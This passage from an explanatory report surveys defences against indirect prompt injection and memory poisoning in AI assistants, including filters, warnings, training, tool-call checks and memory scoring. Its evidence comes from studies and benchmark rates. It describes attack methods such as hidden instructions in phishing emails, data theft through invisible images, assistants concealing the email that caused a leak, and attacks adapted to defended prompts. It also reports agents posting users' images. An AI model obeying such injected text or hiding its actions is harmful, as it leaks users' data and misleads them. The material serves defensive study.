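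Criminals are trying related methods. In October, the security company Barracuda described real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The email it examined had a password-protected attachment and hidden text that could make an assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. The aim was to get the user to open the attachment and then lose their password or install malware, as in ordinary phishing. Barracuda said injected instructions could also tell an assistant to leak data, but it did not say how widespread the campaign was or whether anyone had fallen for it. Khodayari and colleagues found very few instructions to steal data on the open web.

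The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that these thefts are rare than it would be for a crime that victims usually notice, such as burglary. An invisible image can send out data without the user seeing anything, and an assistant may obey an instruction not to mention the email that caused the leak. If the company's servers make the request, the user's computer has no record of it. The companies are best placed to find these thefts, but they have a reason to play them down.

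Stolen logins can also expose a user's data. In September 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that logins for AI services from about 80,000 organisations had appeared in the logs of password-stealing malware. A thief with a working login can read the victim's past chats without tricking the model. Changing the password may not remove an intruder who already has a session open.

OpenAI has also exposed users' data without any outside attacker. It disclosed that its own research agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, according to The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026).

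## Defences and what they stop

Developers can counter an injected instruction at several points: when software fetches the text, when the model reads it, when the model calls a tool and when the assistant saves a memory. Users can also clean up afterwards. Google combines several of these defences in Gemini. A defence at one point may not stop an effect that arises at another. For instance, blocking a web address doesn't stop an assistant from praising a brand in its answer.

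### Filters on incoming text

A filter checks a page, file or email for injected instructions before the model uses it. When this works, it prevents changed answers, unwanted visits, false memories and data theft, because the model never receives the instruction.

Google trained its filters on a catalogue of known attacks, which it built partly from outside researchers' reports. When a user asks Gemini about their files or emails, the filters remove any item with malicious instructions and Gemini answers from the rest. If every item looks unsafe, the user gets a security notice instead of an answer.

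Filters are much better at detecting orders than false statements. Torres and colleagues ran their GhostWriter messages through two existing filters. DataFilter, a Llama model trained to detect injections, caught none of them. PromptArmor, which prompts a general-purpose model to do the same, caught 85% of the messages that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

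Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a scanner designed to stop memory attacks, a language model that searches each document for a passage intended to plant a memory and tries to remove it. The best version, which used Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the passage. But the scanner also reads the hostile text, so an attacker can try to mislead it.

The main drawback of filters for the user is false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injected instructions on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would produce about 1,240 false alarms for every real case. Some would block pages the user needs, such as news articles that quote injected instructions.

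### Warnings and labels

Developers can also leave the text in place and tell the model not to obey it. Google surrounds outside content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore other instructions. This doesn't block any documents, but it works only if the model follows the reminder.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four such defences against their memory attack:

- **Plain warning.** The system prompt tells the assistant not to save memories because of instructions in outside content.
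- **Optimised warning.** An automatic method called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the warning to make it work against evasive attacks.
- **Label.** Software puts tags around outside text to mark it as untrusted, with a strict reminder not to form memories from it.
- **Label and plain warning.** The system uses both.

The researchers tried their original attack and an adapted one, which they developed with access to the format of the defended prompt. The table shows the injection rates for false preferences, beliefs and personal details. Each pair gives the rate for the original attack, then the rate for the adapted one.

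| Model | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Label | Label and plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
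| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The plain warning stopped every attack on Gemini but made little difference to GPT-5.5, which had stored 99.8% of the false memories without it. Stopping every attack on Claude required one of the stronger defences.

The optimised warning was much less effective once the attack adapted to it. The attack's success rate rose from 1.2% to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi. On DeepSeek it rose from 0.4% to 25.2% according to the study's table, though the text gives the second figure as 21.8%. Labels protected GPT-5.5 and Kimi much better but left DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 vulnerable. A company therefore has to test each defence on the model it uses.

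In some cases, the adapted attack did worse than the original. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better, so the higher figure in each pair is more realistic.

Rates were generally lower for agent-action memories, such as a rule to upload files to an outside address, but the weakness was the same. The adapted attack raised Kimi's rate from 2.5% to 37.5% against the optimised warning.

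The two kinds of warning did not stop the assistants from saving memories when users directly asked them to. That check doesn't show whether a user could still ask an assistant to remember something from a document, such as the term dates in a school letter. A strict ban on forming memories from labelled text might block such requests.

### Training the model

Training a model to ignore commands in outside text can also protect against all the observed effects, including changed answers. The user sees no extra warnings or blocked pages. But the model may ignore directions the user wants it to follow, such as those on a form.

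OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for injections that work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model in September, says Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has dropped two older tests because recent models do so well on them.

The security company Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tool use. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over the scenarios. Astra's result is much worse than in the internal test, mainly because the attacker gets more than one try. The internal test also uses GPT-Red, so its attacks may resemble the ones Astra saw in training.

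Anthropic's results vary just as much with the setting. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but many when the model operated a graphical interface. Digital Applied (2026) gives a coding result for Claude Fable 5, released in June.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success |
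|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding with adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

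These rows can't be used to rank the companies, because the tests differ. In June, before Astra, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone. Google relies on staff, automated attackers and outside researchers to find new attacks. It generates variations of each one, uses them to improve its filters and models, and then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence. Gavish reports that this has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini but gives no rates.

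Even a very good score may be weak evidence that a model resists changed answers or false preferences. The Gray Swan attacks on Astra aimed at harmful actions such as stealing data, destroying it or moving money. A model could refuse all of these and still save a false brand preference, because saving preferences looks like a normal part of its job.

Developers can also look for signs of an attack inside the model. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activations whether it was reading a clean document or one containing their attack. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

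A probe could raise an alarm before the assistant saves anything, but only a company with access to the model's internals can use one. It also has to be fitted to each model. A probe transferred to a second model did no better than guessing when a simple method matched the two models' activations. A more careful method raised its AUROC to 0.74–0.85. Like a text filter, a probe needs a very low rate of false alarms to be practical, which AUROC does not measure.

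### When the attacker can keep trying

Security specialists disagree about how useful these improvements are. Willison considers even 99% protection a failing grade. The blog post *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) agrees with OpenAI that prompt injection is like malware, but argues that more training and giant lists of bad prompts won't help. Google argues that layers of defence force attackers to use more resources or choose methods that are easier to spot.

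The arithmetic favours the critics. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Astra's internal score implies a 0.21% failure rate. At that rate, an attacker would have a 3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, 34% within 200 and about 50% within 330.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Given Opus 4.6's 17.8% success rate on a single attempt, the formula predicts that more than 99% of attacks will succeed within 25 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. Some attacks apparently kept failing however often the tester repeated them. The safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%, which is still more than half.

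An attacker can open an account with the assistant the victim uses, try different wordings in private and send the victim only the one that works. This could be very effective, since nearly all the attacks that Pulipaka and colleagues carried over from their simulation to the real ChatGPT website worked there. Even a filter with a high average success rate therefore gives little protection from an email that the attacker has already tested against it.

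Most people who write injected instructions put little effort into them, and models rarely obey the crude ones found on ordinary websites. For example, a company that puts a promotional prompt behind a button on its blog may never check whether it works. A filter that stops 99% of such attempts prevents nearly all the harm they would cause.

The critics are right about targeted theft, where one successful injection can expose a whole mailbox, but filters are still useful. A sensible designer would use filters and training to reduce the number of successful injections. When deciding what the assistant may do without asking the user, the designer would assume that some injections will still succeed.

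### Checks on tool calls

Ordinary software can check a tool call and refuse it or ask the user first, even after the model has followed an injected instruction. These checks can stop unwanted site visits, data theft and changes to the user's files or accounts, but not slanted answers.

Blocking addresses works best when the rule is simple. Google does not let Gemini display images from outside addresses, which blocks the image route that EchoLeak used in Copilot. Gemini also checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with a notice. A link to a phishing site too new for Safe Browsing to recognise could still get through. Users lose outside images and may occasionally lose a harmless link.

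Some of Gemini's checks are rules in a central system, covering web addresses, confirmations and the order in which the assistant may use its tools. Gavish says Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model, which makes them useful against a new attack. OpenAI similarly limits which addresses ChatGPT opens automatically. Such rules can still miss attacks that steal data one letter at a time, like those on ChatGPT and Claude.

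An assistant can ask the user to confirm actions that are sometimes legitimate. Gemini, for example, may ask before deleting a calendar event. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026), OpenAI added an "Elevated Risk" label in February to warn users before potentially dangerous actions, such as opening external links.

OpenAI measured the effect of confirmations in simulated workplace tasks with confusing instructions and permissions. It gave the models a policy on when to stop and ask for approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate was already low and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

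These tasks tested judgement more broadly than resistance to injected text, so they are only indirect evidence. The policy also works only if the model follows its instructions. For firmer protection, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that the application's own code check every tool call against what the user is authorised to do. It also recommends that a person always approve payments, data exports and destructive actions.

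Asking users for confirmation interrupts them, and it fails when they can't see what is wrong. If a false memory has replaced a colleague's email address with the attacker's, a request to approve a message to that colleague will look routine.

### Checks on new memories

Any check on memory writes has to distinguish false memories from the many ordinary ones an assistant saves. Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, which checks each memory before the assistant stores it and can check it again on retrieval. The least strict of its three levels asks a language model whether the information is likely to be useful, which blocks few attacks with most models.

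At the middle level, the model gives the proposed memory four scores between 0 and 1: its future usefulness $u$, its reliability $r$, its type $t$ and its origin $o$. A formula then combines them into a usefulness score $U$ and a vulnerability score $V$:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t(1 - o)$$

The assistant stores the memory only if $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score $V$ is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from an untrusted email gets a vulnerability score of 0.8 and is not stored.

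A preference, however, has a type score of only 0.5. Even if its origin is unknown and scores zero, $V$ cannot exceed 0.5, so a false preference always passes the vulnerability test. AM-Sentry can reject it only for being useless or unreliable. A changed email address passes even more easily, because contact information has a type score of 0.1. This may help explain why the middle level still admitted at least 70% of the false memories with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

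The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the memory could change the assistant's behaviour, whether its source is trustworthy and whether it contradicts existing memories. A second model then checks for signs that injected text has misled the first. This reduced the average injection rate to 15% across three of the four models tested. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, had difficulty following the format, and its injection rate was still 77%.

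The retrieval check drops memories that are irrelevant, contain instructions or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With this check and the strictest level together, the complete attack succeeded in less than 12% of cases on average, or 20% with Llama. The assistants' accuracy on questions about a simulated working week fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. AM-Sentry also needs extra model calls to judge the memories, which take time and money.

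Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it. The 12% figure could therefore be optimistic, since Pulipaka and colleagues' optimised warnings also looked strong until the attack was adapted to them.

Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a post for the security company Forcepoint, proposes storing each memory with a record of its source, its date, whether the user confirmed it and a risk score. The score depends on five things:

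- how trustworthy the source is
- wording meant to last, such as "from now on" (30 points)
- a contact, company or web domain that the organisation has not encountered before (30 points)
- a conflict with an existing memory (40 points)
- a sensitive subject, such as payment details (20 points)

The system could reject a high-scoring memory, isolate it or ask the user about it. For example, if a web page named a new official travel provider, the system would detect the conflict with the existing provider and hold the new entry for confirmation.

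Faizan published no test results, but his post includes a simplified program to illustrate the idea. It gives a memory 25 points if the user has not confirmed it and 25 for each suspicious pattern, and treats a total of 50 as risky. A false note that the user prefers a certain brand of heat pump would score 25 and pass. An accurate but unconfirmed note containing the word "booking" would reach 50. A working version would need better rules, and Faizan suggests adding a language model to judge meaning.

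TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* raises the broader objection that scoring makes poisoning harder, but the assistant still relies on any false memory that gets through as if it were its own experience. Checking memories again when the assistant retrieves them, which Faizan also proposes, would partly address this.

Researchers are testing several other defences against false memories. *MemSentry* (2026) describes MIVL, which combines a memory's source, wording and conflicts with other memories into one score, and MEMSHIELD, which looks for groups of coordinated false memories when the system retrieves them. Another approach adds a cryptographic signature to each memory to show which part of the system wrote it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature does not show that the memory is true. In a chat assistant, the assistant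 itself saves the false memory with its normal memory tool, so the memory would have a valid signature.

Labelling memories by source is similarly difficult because the tool call that saves a memory need not identify which sentence in the context window prompted it. To be safe, software could mark every memory saved after the assistant has read outside text, but this would also mark many genuine ones.

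Asking users to approve memories before saving them works particularly well against false preferences, because people know what they like. If an assistant asks to save a preference for an unfamiliar brand, the user can say no. Approval would also expose the hidden part of a "Summarize with AI" prompt. But frequent requests would make memory tiresome to use, and a program that writes memories in the background would have to hold them until the user returned.

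### Finding and removing false memories

If the earlier checks fail, someone has to notice the false memory and delete it. TechRadar recommends occasionally reading the entries in the memory settings, but concedes that many people never look. Checking them takes little time and works best when the assistant keeps a complete list of separate entries.

Memories could also expire. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia recommends that companies record where and when each memory originated, then review unverified ones and let them expire. This would limit attacks that lie dormant for months. Users would have to repeat some genuine preferences, though perhaps not many if only memories from outside text expired.

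Good records would make deletion easier too. If a user discovered that a web page had planted a false memory, the assistant could remove every entry from that page. It would also need to trace any later memories based on the false one. Deletion cannot recover data that has already left the account or undo a purchase the user made on the assistant's advice.
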